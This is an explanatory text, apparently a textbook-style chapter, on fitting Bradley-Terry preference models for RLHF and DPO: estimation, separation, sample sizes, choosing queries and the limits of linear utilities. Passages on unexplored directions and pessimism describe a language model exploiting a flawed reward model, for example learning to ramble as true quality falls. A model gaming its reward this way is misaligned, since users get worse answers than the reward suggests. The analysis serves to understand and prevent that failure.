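The ratio between two weights does not have this problem. Both readers would give up two points of brevity for one point of correctness. Similarly, suppose someone choosing a flat has a weight of −0.01 for each pound of monthly rent and −0.1 for each minute of travel to work. They would pay £10 more a month to save a minute. If they chose more carelessly, both weights might fall by half, but the £10 would not change.

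Li and Xu note that one can also fix the scale of utility in other ways and then estimate the noise. For example, an analyst might set the utility of the worst possible outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The noise is then measured relative to the difference in utility between those two outcomes. This convention does not make two people's utilities comparable if they disagree about which outcome is best.

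Some decisions under risk can be made without knowing the scale of the utilities. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system choosing between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The decision depends on the ratio of the gap between good and mediocre to the gap between mediocre and catastrophic. Multiplying every utility by 2 doesn't change that ratio. But if people find one gap harder to judge than the other, the noise differs between the comparisons, and the estimated ratio may be wrong.

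Recording response times as well as choices might help separate strength of preference from noise, because people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a model to assign larger utility differences to faster choices. Because some people are quicker than others, they compared response times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. In simulations, their model matched the accuracy of the ordinary BTL model using 61% to 83% as much data.

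Real response times were much less helpful. In a set of human judgements of LLM answers, the correlation between an annotator's response time and consensus among annotators was typically only −0.08. The correlation between response time and text length was 0.47, so slow responses mostly reflected longer texts. Consensus was a better measure of preference strength, but it is also a frequency of choice, so it too can reflect how easy a difference is to see.

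### How direct preference optimisation uses the cancellation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an LLM on comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because a hard-to-compute term in the reward depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

In the last stage of standard RLHF, developers adjust the LLM to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the LLM as it was before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the adjusted LLM gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model. The best possible π for a reward r is

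π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

A high reward makes an answer more likely, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. To calculate Z(x) exactly, we would have to sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers 100 tokens long.

Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

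The last term is the same for every answer to x, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of b from that of a. The BTL model becomes

P(a chosen over b | x) = σ(β log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x))).

Every term on the right-hand side is easy to compute from the two models, so the developer can adjust π directly, by maximum likelihood, to fit the recorded choices. The reward is now implicit in the LLM's own probabilities.

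We can check this with a prompt that has only two possible answers, A and B, with rewards of 3.5 and 3.0. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and β is 1, then Z is 26.6, and the best LLM gives A with probability 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. The implicit rewards are log(0.62 / 0.5) = 0.22 and log(0.38 / 0.5) = −0.28. Both are lower than the original rewards by log Z, or 3.28, so they still differ by 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to some reward of this form, so DPO can in principle represent every set of preferences that the BTL model can.

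The prompt's term cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) considers data in which people rate single answers. With no second answer to subtract, the developer has to learn the prompt's term separately. *From r to Q* (2024), which analyses DPO one token at a time, also requires the compared answers to start from the same point. Comparisons between answers to different prompts can help an explicit reward model, but in DPO they would leave two different values of Z that don't cancel.

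Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the trained LLM, but rescaling the reward does. The best LLM multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β). If β is 0.1 and the rewards differ by 0.5, the odds change by a factor of about 148. If the labellers had the same preferences but were twice as noisy, the fitted difference would be 0.25 and the factor would be only about 12. So a developer who hires more careful labellers without adjusting β may get an LLM that is much further from the reference model.

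### Answers unlike those people compared

Directions that the comparisons never covered can cause harm only if someone uses the model to make predictions about them. Training an LLM against a reward model can do this, because it amounts to a search for high-scoring answers, and the search can go in any direction.

Many different weights perfectly fit the developer's data, which cover only A, B and C, so the choice among them depends on the fitting procedure. Li and Xu show that the part of the weights that affects none of the compared pairs can always be removed. Here, (1, 0.5) is the sum of 0.25 × (1, −1), which the data determine, and 0.75 × (1, 1), which affects none of the pairs. Removing the second part leaves (0.25, −0.25). A procedure that slightly penalises large weights would give nearly the same weights.

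These weights reproduce every choice among A, B and C, but they put a negative weight on brevity, which the reader likes. Each point of brevity that an answer loses raises its reward by 0.25 and lowers the reader's utility by 0.5, so an LLM trained on this reward would learn to ramble. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons among A, B and C would not reveal this fault, because it only appears when two answers differ in some direction other than (1, −1).

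Real data rarely leave a direction completely uncovered, but poorly covered directions pose a similar danger. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where always choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 units of utility on average. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a related result about DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed dataset. To be sure of finding the best LLM, these methods need data that cover the answers of every LLM that training might produce, whereas methods that generate new answers during training need data that cover only the best LLM's answers.

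Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means giving lower scores to kinds of answers that are rare in the data. They prove that this works well if the data cover the best answers adequately. With data only on A, B and C, a pessimistic developer would avoid rambling answers, but would also choose A over D, even though the reader prefers D. Where possible, the developer would do better to show some people A and D and ask them to choose.

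## Estimating the weights from comparisons

Fitting the linear BTL model means finding the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. For comparison i, let z_i be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, so that the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(w · z_i). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss, which the fit minimises:

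L(w) = −Σ log σ(w · z_i).

This is the loss for logistic regression on feature differences, without the usual intercept. An intercept would add a constant to the log-odds of whichever option comes first in the record, like the home advantage in Yan's model. Including one by accident can ruin the fit. If an analyst enters every comparison as chosen minus rejected, every outcome is a "yes", and a huge intercept fits them all even if every feature weight is zero.

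### Learning from surprising choices

The gradient of the loss is

∇L(w) = −Σ (1 − σ(w · z_i)) z_i.

The factor 1 − σ(w · z_i) is the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, so it measures how surprising the recorded choice was. A gradient descent step adds each feature difference z_i to the weights in proportion to this factor.

Suppose we know nothing about a reader and start from w = (0, 0). The reader picks A over B. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.5, and the feature difference is (1, −1), so a step of size 1 takes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The weight on brevity is now negative, although this reader likes brevity, because the reader chose the longer answer in the only comparison so far. Next, the reader compares A with D, which is equally correct and one point briefer, and picks D. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.38, so the step adds 0.62 ×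 (0, 1), and the weights become (0.5, 0.12).

The Elo ratings used in chess work the same way. The winner of a game gains points in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and the loser's rating drops by the same amount. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, show that each Elo update is one gradient step on the BTL loss, with the players' ratings as the weights. Elo takes one step per game, which suits players whose strength changes. To fit a fixed record of choices, we keep taking steps until the gradient is zero.

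In small cases we can find that point by hand. Suppose A beats B in 62 of 100 trials, and D beats A in 62 of 100. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(62 − 100σ(w₁ − w₂)) × (1, −1) + (62 − 100σ(w₂)) × (0, 1) = (0, 0).

Both brackets must be zero, so w₂ = log(62/38) = 0.49 and w₁ − w₂ is also 0.49. The estimated weights are therefore (0.98, 0.49), and the reader's true weights are (1, 0.5).

With two pairs and two weights, the fit reproduces both frequencies exactly. Suppose that D also beats B in 80 of 100 trials. The weights fitted to the first two pairs predict 73 wins, so no weights match all three frequencies. The best fit is now (1.22, 0.61), which predicts 65, 65 and 77 wins, compared with the observed 62, 62 and 80. The errors cancel out for each feature, so the fitted model predicts exactly the totals in the reader's chosen answers, which are 842 points of correctness and 500 of brevity.

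### Why there is only one best fit

The second derivatives of the loss form the Hessian matrix,

H(w) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ, where p_i = σ(w · z_i),

and z_i z_iᵀ is the table of products of the entries of z_i. If we move the weights in some direction v, the loss curves by Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(v · z_i)². No term in this sum can be negative, so the loss is convex, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The curvature is zero only in directions that no comparison covers. If the feature differences span the feature space, there is therefore at most one minimum, and every sound fitting procedure finds the same weights.

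This no longer holds when developers also train the earlier layers of a reward network. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the loss with unlimited data, but their error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that does not shrink as the data grow. They leave open whether a better bound exists.

The inverse of the Hessian approximates the covariance of the estimated weights in large samples. For the 100 comparisons of A with B and the 100 of D with A, it gives standard errors of 0.29 for correctness and 0.21 for brevity. The estimate for correctness was 0.98, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.55. These 200 comparisons show that this reader values correctness, but only roughly how much.

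### When no finite fit exists

If the reader picks A over B every time, the log-odds that match the data are infinite. Increasing w₁ − w₂ then always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

Statisticians call this problem separation. It occurs when there is a direction v for which v · z_i is at least zero in every comparison and positive in at least one. Moving the weights along v then makes some recorded choices more probable and none less probable, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. A reader whose choices all agree with some set of weights produces separation even if no pair appears twice. Separation is also certain when the feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more comparisons than features, because some weights then give every recorded choice log-odds as high as we like.

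Small samples often separate by chance. If our reader compares A with B five times and D with A five times, there is a 19% chance that they make the same choice all five times for at least one pair, in which case no finite weights give the best fit.

Software still returns weights in these cases, but they depend on when the program stops or on what the analyst has added to the loss. Analysts commonly add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ (Stanford slides). Suppose the reader picks A over B five times out of five, and we estimate only the utility difference between them. The estimate is 1.2 with λ = 1, 2.8 with λ = 0.1, and 4.7 with λ = 0.01. For the same five choices, the model's probability that the reader picks A therefore ranges from 0.77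 to 0.99. Li and Xu note that, in separated data generally, the penalty mostly determines how large the weights are in the direction in which they would otherwise grow without limit.

They instead favour the Firth correction, which subtracts half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant from the loss. This discourages weights that make the choices nearly certain, because the Hessian is then close to zero. In the example, the correction is equivalent to adding half a win for each answer. The score becomes 5.5 to 0.5, and the estimated utility difference is log 11, or about 2.4. The corrected fit is finite whenever the feature differences span the space, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a λ. However, the corrected loss is generally not convex.

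### How many responses are enough

Many theoretical results avoid separation by assuming a limit on the size of the weights. Li and Xu use no such limit and no penalty. They prove that, for a fixed list of questions chosen by the researcher, a finite fit is very likely if the number of responses grows like d^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. The number that suffices is larger when the choices are more lopsided or the questions cover the feature space less evenly.

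Estimating the weights accurately takes more data. The number of comparisons that Li and Xu show is sufficient for the fit to be about as accurate as any method could be in the worst case grows at a rate between d^1.5 and d², depending on how evenly the uncertainty is spread across directions. One reason is that the estimates are biased. If a reader picks one option 90 times in 100, the estimated log-odds are 2.20. Five more wins would raise the estimate by 0.75, while five fewer would lower it by only 0.46, so random errors do not average out. This bias shrinks faster than the random error as data accumulate, but with many weights it can remain the larger of the two until there is a lot of data.

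In Li and Xu's simulations, a finite fit required fewer responses than an accurate one. With 50 weights, most datasets of up to 150 responses had no finite fit. Nearly all datasets had one before the number of responses reached 50^1.5, or about 354, so the theorem requires more responses than were needed here. But the typical error came close to the theoretical minimum only at about 1,650 responses.

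Li and Xu found a similar pattern with questions from a real survey, in which university employees chose between hypothetical flights that differed in price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. The model had 24 weights because the importance of each flight feature could depend on facts about the respondent. They fitted it to the real answers and then simulated new answers from a rescaled version of the fitted model. With 48 responses or fewer, a finite fit almost never existed. With 192 responses, one nearly always existed, but its errors were still well above the minimum. The Firth correction was steadier, and its error was close to the minimum by 576 responses.

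For a reward network whose last hidden layer has 4,096 numbers, d^1.5 is about 262,000 and d² is about 17 million. According to the Stanford slides, production datasets contain 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons or more. The theorems omit constants and give sufficient rather than necessary numbers of comparisons, so a developer cannot use them to calculate how many to collect. But they suggest that a new last layer of this size needs a penalty or some other form of regularization, which will partly determine its weights.

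### Errors in the directions that people compared

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fit in a way that takes account of which comparisons people made. They define the covariance of the feature differences as

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ,

where n is the number of comparisons. If the fitted weights are off by Δ, they measure the error as √(Δᵀ Σ_D Δ). This is the square root of the average of (Δ · z_i)², so it is the typical error in the log-odds for the pairs in the data. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out a small term for directions that the data barely cover, it is

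√(Δᵀ Σ_D Δ) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)).

Here C is a constant, and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, given the largest utility difference allowed. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy. Raising the largest allowed utility difference from 1 to 5 lowers γ and makes the bound about 30 times larger, because nearly unanimous choices give little information about the size of the difference.

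Weights can have a small error by this measure and still be wrong. The weights (0.25, −0.25) fit every choice among A, B and C, so their error on those data is exactly zero, but the weight on brevity has the wrong sign.

Bower and Balzano bound the ordinary distance between the fitted and true weights. Their bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. One poorly covered direction therefore makes the bound large for all the weights. Li and Xu's bound adds up the uncertainty in each direction instead of treating every direction as the worst, so it can be much tighter when only a few directions are poorly covered.

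### A bad choice that more data do not prevent

An error in just one direction that the comparisons barely cover can prevent us from finding a high-scoring option. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example of four options, where the true weights on the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
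| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons in the dataset, all but one are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in feature 2, so the fit estimates the weight on feature 2 very accurately. The last comparison is between options 2 and 3, which differ only in feature 1. Option 3 is better, but option 2 wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it does, that win is the only evidence on feature 1, which is a case of separation. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, so the weight on feature 1 becomes large and positive instead of infinite. Options 1 and 2 then have the highest scores, and anyone who picks the top-scoring option gets at least 1 unit less utility than from option 4.

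In large samples the average loss is therefore about 0.27, however many times people compare options 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues use this example to state that the loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons, although their proof covers only n above 500. They connect this loss with what happens when developers train LLMs against a reward model, where the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls.

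A pessimistic chooser avoids this loss by giving each option the lowest score it gets under any weights reasonably compatible with the data, rather than its score under the fitted weights. With only one comparison on feature 1, its weight could be almost anything, so options 1 and 2 get very low scores. The score of option 4 depends only on feature 2. As n grows, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks towards zero for option 4 but not for options 1 and 2, and the average loss disappears.

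Nobody compared option 4 with anything, but the data still cover it because it differs from option 3 in the same way that option 1 differs from option 2. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the pessimistic method requires only that the data cover the best option. They also prove that, among problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

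However, because comparisons reveal only differences, the chooser has to score options relative to a reference point, and the result depends on that reference point. In the example, the reference is a vector of zeros, which happens to be option 3. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here would be option 2. With that reference, options 3 and 4 both differ from it in the uncertain feature, so a pessimistic chooser would stay with option 1 or 2 and lose about 1 unit. Pessimism protects against leaving the reference point on weak evidence, which is useful only if the reference point is a reasonable choice. The same is true of the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the reference model, which Zhu and colleagues see as a practical form of pessimism.

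### Fitting rankings

When labellers rank several answers, a developer can fit the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking or split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true weights if people rank as Plackett–Luce describes, and that fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples. The pairs in a ranking are not independent, so treating them as separate comparisons loses some of the ranking's information.

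The split fit has an advantage that may outweigh this. It still converges on the right weights if labellers rank the answers by removing the worst first, because the probabilities for pairs are the same in either order. The full-ranking fit relies on labellers choosing the best first.

### Which pairs to ask about

A comparison with choice probability p and feature difference z adds p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the Hessian, so how much we learn from it depends on both p and z. The Stanford slides describe comparisons with p near 0.5 as the most informative, which is true for a fixed z because p(1 − p) is largest there. But when a reader chooses between two identical answers, p is 0.5 and z is zero, so we learn nothing from the choice.

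Suppose a reader gives brevity a weight of 0.5. If two answers differ by one point of brevity and nothing else, the reader picks the briefer one 62% of the time, and the comparison adds 0.24 to the information about the weight. If they differ by five points, the reader picks the briefer one 92% of the time, and the comparison adds 1.75, about seven times as much. At 20 points the choice is almost certain, and the comparison adds only 0.02. When we can choose the size of the difference, the best pair for estimating a single weight is one where one answer is chosen about 92% of the time.

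The direction of the feature difference also matters. Zhu and colleagues recommend asking about the pair whose feature difference z is least well covered so far, meaning the one with the largest value of zᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If the data so far consist of comparisons between A and B, and λ = 0.01, this value is 1 for another comparison of A with B and about 50 for a comparison of D with A.

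Researchers who have to fix all their questions in advance can use a similar idea. Li and Xu use a D-optimal design, the list of questions that maximises the determinant of Σ z_i z_iᵀ, to make the region of plausible weights small. Their criterion leaves out p(1 − p) because the choice probabilities are unknown before the questions are asked. A researcher who asks questions one at a time can estimate these probabilities from earlier answers.

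There may be no single best rule for choosing which pairs to compare. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* reports simulations in which each item has its own score and no features. Asking about the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose pairs that would spread the estimated scores further apart relative to their uncertainty.

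### Learning from people who never make mistakes

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that weights are not always easy to learn, even from people who always choose the option with the higher utility. They assume that the weights are not negative and add up to 1, because choices without noise do not determine the scale of utility. They distinguish two goals, predicting new choices and recovering the weights.

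If new pairs come from the same source as the old ones, the number of comparisons needed to predict choices at a given error rate grows only in proportion to the number of features, whatever the source.

Recovering the weights can be impossible. Suppose that in every pair, one option is better on every feature. For example, option D has features (3, 2) and the other answer has features (2, 1). Anyone with positive weights who makes no mistakes picks D. We can predict these choices perfectly but learn nothing about the weights from them, however many we collect, so accurate predictions are no evidence that the weights are right. The proof relies on an unhelpful source of pairs, and random samples from other sources may still reveal the weights.

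BTL noise would make the same pairs informative. D's utility is higher by w₁ + w₂, so a reader with weights (1, 0.5) picks D 82% of the time, and a reader with weights (3, 1) picks D 98% of the time. If people never chose the worse option, we would learn only which option is better. As Ge and colleagues explain, the noise helps because the model specifies exactly how the error rate depends on the utility difference. If we did not know that relationship, we could not infer the utility difference from the error rate.

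Noise makes the other goal, predicting which option has the higher utility, harder. Ge and colleagues prove that, with BTL noise, no method can do this efficiently for every possible source of pairs. The difficulty comes from near-ties. If two options differ in utility by 0.01, people choose the better one 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 160,000 comparisons before the 0.25-point difference from 50% is twice the standard error. The result treats all wrong predictions as equally bad, though picking the wrong option here would lose only 0.01 units of utility. Ge and colleagues also show that efficient prediction is possible again for sources that do not produce too many near-ties.

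If we can choose the questions, noise-free answers let us estimate the weights precisely. Suppose the weights on correctness and brevity are w and 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. We first ask whether the person would give up one point of brevity for one of correctness. If they would, w is above 0.5. We then ask whether they would give up three points of brevity for one of correctness. If they would not, w is below 0.75. Next, we ask whether they would give up five points of brevity for three of correctness, which tests whether w is above 0.625. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.001. For d features, the number of questions needed in Ge and colleagues' version of this search grows roughly as d log d.

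Noisy answers can be handled by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If the answers split almost evenly, the person must be nearly indifferent between the options, which is also good evidence about the weights. A maximum likelihood fit could get more information from the same answers because it also uses the size of each majority.

The search assumes that we can construct two options with any feature difference we want. This is easy for hypothetical flights with a stated price and carbon footprint, but much harder for chatbot answers, because someone would have to write two texts whose hidden-layer numbers differ in exactly the required way. Developers can instead generate many answers and pick the most informative pairs, but they can then learn only about directions in which those answers differ.

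## What a linear utility can and cannot represent

Under a linear utility, the exchange rate between any two features is constant. A reader with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity would give up two points of brevity for one of correctness, however long or short the answer already is. The person choosing a flat, who would pay £10 a month to save a minute of travel, would pay the same amount to cut the journey from 60 minutes to 59 or from 10 to 9.

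A linear utility cannot represent several ordinary tastes. A reader may value brevity only in a correct answer, so the value of one feature depends on another. Someone may want an answer short enough to read on a phone and not care how much shorter it gets. Someone else may like tea best at 60 degrees and less when it is hotter or cooler, but a linear utility of temperature makes hotter tea always better or always worse.

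Each of these people can have one consistent score for every option. Suppose a reader who likes balanced answers gives A, B and C utilities of 6.5, 7 and 5.5. This reader picks B over A 62% of the time, A over C 73% and B over C 82%. The log-odds of these choices are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the first two add up to the third, as the BTL model requires. But A is one unit higher than B in correctness and one unit lower in brevity, and B differs from C in the same way. A linear utility of these two features would therefore make the log-odds of A over B equal to those of B over C, but here they are −0.5 and 1.5.

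### Ranking along one direction

Each answer can be represented as a point on a plane, with correctness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis. The weights define a direction on this plane, and a linear utility ranks answers by how far along that direction they lie. Answers with equal utility lie on a line perpendicular to that direction.

B is the midpoint of A and C, so its utility is always halfway between theirs. The ranking is A, B, C if correctness has the larger weight and C, B, A if brevity does. If the weights are equal, all three tie. The other four strict rankings are impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) makes the same point with three evenly spaced options on a line.

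To test whether any weights can satisfy a list of strict preferences, we subtract the worse option's features from the better option's for each preference. No weights satisfy the list exactly when some of these differences, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to zero. To put B first, both B − A = (−1, 1) and B − C = (1, −1) would need positive utility, but they sum to zero. An option whose features are an average of other options' features can therefore never come strictly first.

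We can also count the possible rankings. For each pair of options, the weights that make a person indifferent between them form a line through the origin. These lines divide the plane of possible weights into sectors, and all the weights in a sector give the same ranking. With m options there are at most m(m − 1)/2 lines, so at most m(m − 1) rankings. The answers A, B, C and D give only four different lines, because the three pairs among A, B and C share one. That allows eight of the 24 possible rankings. A reader who likes both qualities can have only three of these: D, A, B, C; D, C, B, A; and C, D, B, A.

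With more features, the lines become planes and then hyperplanes. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, give a formula from a 1967 result by Thomas Cover. If Q(m, d) is the number of rankings of m options with d features, then

Q(m, d) = Q(m − 1, d) + (m − 1) Q(m − 1, d − 1),

starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(m, 1) = 2.

| Options | All rankings | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features |
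|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 2 | 42 | 352 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 |

These numbers are best read as maximums. Finlayson and colleagues state the formula for options in general position. With two features, they take this to mean that no option's feature vector is a multiple of another's. A, B and C meet that condition but allow only two rankings instead of six.

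For a fixed number of features, the number of rankings of m items that a linear utility can produce grows only like a power of m (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*), whereas the number of all rankings grows like m factorial. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a language model that ranks 32,000 tokens using 400 hidden numbers can produce about 10^2,600 of the roughly 10^130,000 possible rankings.

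This limit should seldom matter when a reward model ranks answers to a single prompt. With d features, a linear utility can put up to d + 1 options in any order, provided their feature differences are linearly independent. A reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer could therefore put 4,097 such answers in any order, and labellers seldom see more than a handful per prompt. An answer's features are also unlikely to be an exact average of other answers' features in so many dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) finds that a similar problem, in which a classifier can never rank some class first, is possible but rare in practice. Linearity restricts a reward model mainly because the same weights have to work for every prompt.

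### What new features can repair

Multiplying correctness by brevity gives a third feature, with values of 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. B is no longer the midpoint, and all six rankings of the three answers become possible. Weights of (1, 0.5, 1) produce exactly the utilities of the reader who likes balance:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Product | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 |
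| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The exchange rate between correctness and brevity now depends on the answer. Starting from A, which is correct but long, another point of correctness adds 2 to the utility and another point of brevity adds 3.5. Starting from C, which is short but mostly wrong, another point of correctness adds 4 and another point of brevity adds 1.5. This reader cares more about whichever quality the answer lacks. The utility is still linear in the weights, so we can fit it by the same logistic regression, with a convex loss.

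A new feature helps only if it is not a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, B would still be halfway between A and C if we added "correctness plus brevity" as a feature.

Li and Xu list several other feature maps that are linear in the weights. Indicator features, which equal 1 if an option has some property and 0 otherwise, are standard in conjoint analysis, a method market researchers use to learn what people value in a product. An indicator for each possible brevity score would let each score have its own utility, with no assumption about the shape of the utility curve.

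Breakpoints work similarly for a continuous attribute. The analyst divides its range into intervals and creates a feature for each one. The feature is 0 below the interval, rises steadily from 0 to 1 across it, and stays at 1 above it. Its weight is the utility gained by crossing the interval. If brevity has breakpoints at 0, 1, 2 and 3, A has features (1, 0, 0), B has (1, 1, 0) and C has (1, 1, 1). Weights of (1, 1, −0.5) describe a reader who likes brevity up to 2 points and finds answers beyond that too short. If this reader also gives each point of correctness a weight of 0.5, the utilities of A, B and C are 2.5, 3 and 2, so B ranks first.

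Breakpoints and indicators for single attributes let a linear utility represent satiation and an ideal middle value, but the utility is still a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. Representing a reader who values brevity only in correct answers requires a feature that combines brevity and correctness. In the extreme case on Li and Xu's list, every option has its own indicator, whose weight is that option's utility.

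### Distance from an ideal

Some tastes are easier to describe by a favourite point than by weights. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favourite combination of features, t, and an option's utility falls as its distance from t grows. *Permutations of point sets in ℝ^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) studies the rankings this model allows, using the example of voters who rank candidates by how close the candidates' positions are to their own on several issues.

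If utility is minus the squared distance, expanding the square gives

u(y) = −‖φ(y) − t‖² = 2t · φ(y) − ‖φ(y)‖² − ‖t‖².

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in comparisons. The remaining terms are linear in the original features and one new feature, the sum of their squares. For a reader whose ideal is B, at (2, 2), the weights are (4, 4, −1). The sum of squares is 10 for A, 8 for B, 10 for C and 13 for D, so the utilities are 6, 8, 6 and 7. B beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and it is also more likely than not to beat D, even though D is more correct and equally brief.

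One extra feature is enough for everyone if they all measure distance in the same way and differ only in their ideals. If people also differ in how much each feature counts towards distance, the model needs a separate square for each feature, and if the features interact, it also needs products of features. The model must also use squared distance. Plain distance gives the same rankings but different choice probabilities, and its square root prevents the ideal from being written as a set of weights on the features.

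Ideal points allow more rankings than linear utilities of the same features. Carbonero and colleagues report a maximum of 18 rankings for four options in a plane, compared with 12 for linear utilities. For n evenly spaced options on a line, they find 2n − 2 rankings, so four of the six rankings of A, B and C are possible. B, the middle option, can now come first but still never last, because no ideal point is further from B than from both A and C. A very distant ideal point gives the same ranking as a linear utility, because the circles around it are almost straight near the options. For example, a preference for lower rent can be represented by an ideal rent far below any on the market.

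### The price of unrestricted features

A linear utility can represent any utility function if we can choose the features freely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) remark in *The Sign Estimator* that assuming linearity is "without loss" if we allow general feature maps. To prove this for a single person, let the feature φ(x, y) be their utility u(x, y) and give it a weight of 1. For 100 people, use their 100 utilities as features, and let each person give a weight of 1 to their own and 0 to the rest.

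Building these features requires already knowing the utilities, but a developer has to choose a feature map before seeing how people value the options. A map rich enough to contain any plausible utility needs many weights. Adding all squares and products turns 12 features into 90, and 4,096 features into about 8.4 million. Since the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, most preference datasets are far too small to fit the second map unless a strong penalty constrains the weights.

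Giving every answer its own indicator also limits generalisation, because comparisons of existing answers give no information about a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues face this problem when they add a correction to each option's linear reward. For a reader with weights (1, 0.5), adding slightly more than 0.5 to B's score puts B above A. The size of the corrections usefully measures how far preferences are from linear. But the corrections don't help with answers nobody has compared, so Nasipuri and colleagues treat only the linear part as fit to deploy.

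The weights also become harder to interpret. In the model with the product feature, correctness has a weight of 1, but that is the value of another point of correctness only in an answer with zero brevity. If we measured brevity from 2 instead of from 0, the weight on correctness would become 3, and every prediction would stay the same. A developer who read the weights as a list of what the reader cares about would therefore reach different conclusions depending on where we set the zero point for brevity. We can still say what another point of correctness is worth to this reader, but only for a particular answer.

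### Tests on individual people's choices

Pooled data are a poor test of linearity, since a pattern in many people's combined choices may describe none of them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted models to each person's choices separately. They compared a linear utility with one that also includes the square of every feature, and tested both on held-out choices by the same person.

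| Choices between | People | Average comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | People for whom squares helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 |
| Recipients of donated food | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 |
| Groups in a trolley problem | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 |
| LLM responses | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 |

Participants in the kidney study chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The patients differed in years of life gained, years waiting, weekly work hours, obesity and elderly dependants. Adding squared terms to the linear model improved the predictions for most participants, so at least some of their utilities are curved. Some questions appeared more than once, and Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate from the inconsistent answers that no model of an individual could exceed 93.1% accuracy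 on those questions. The linear model reached 89.9% and the model with squared terms 92.5%, so the squared terms seem to have captured most of what the linear model missed.

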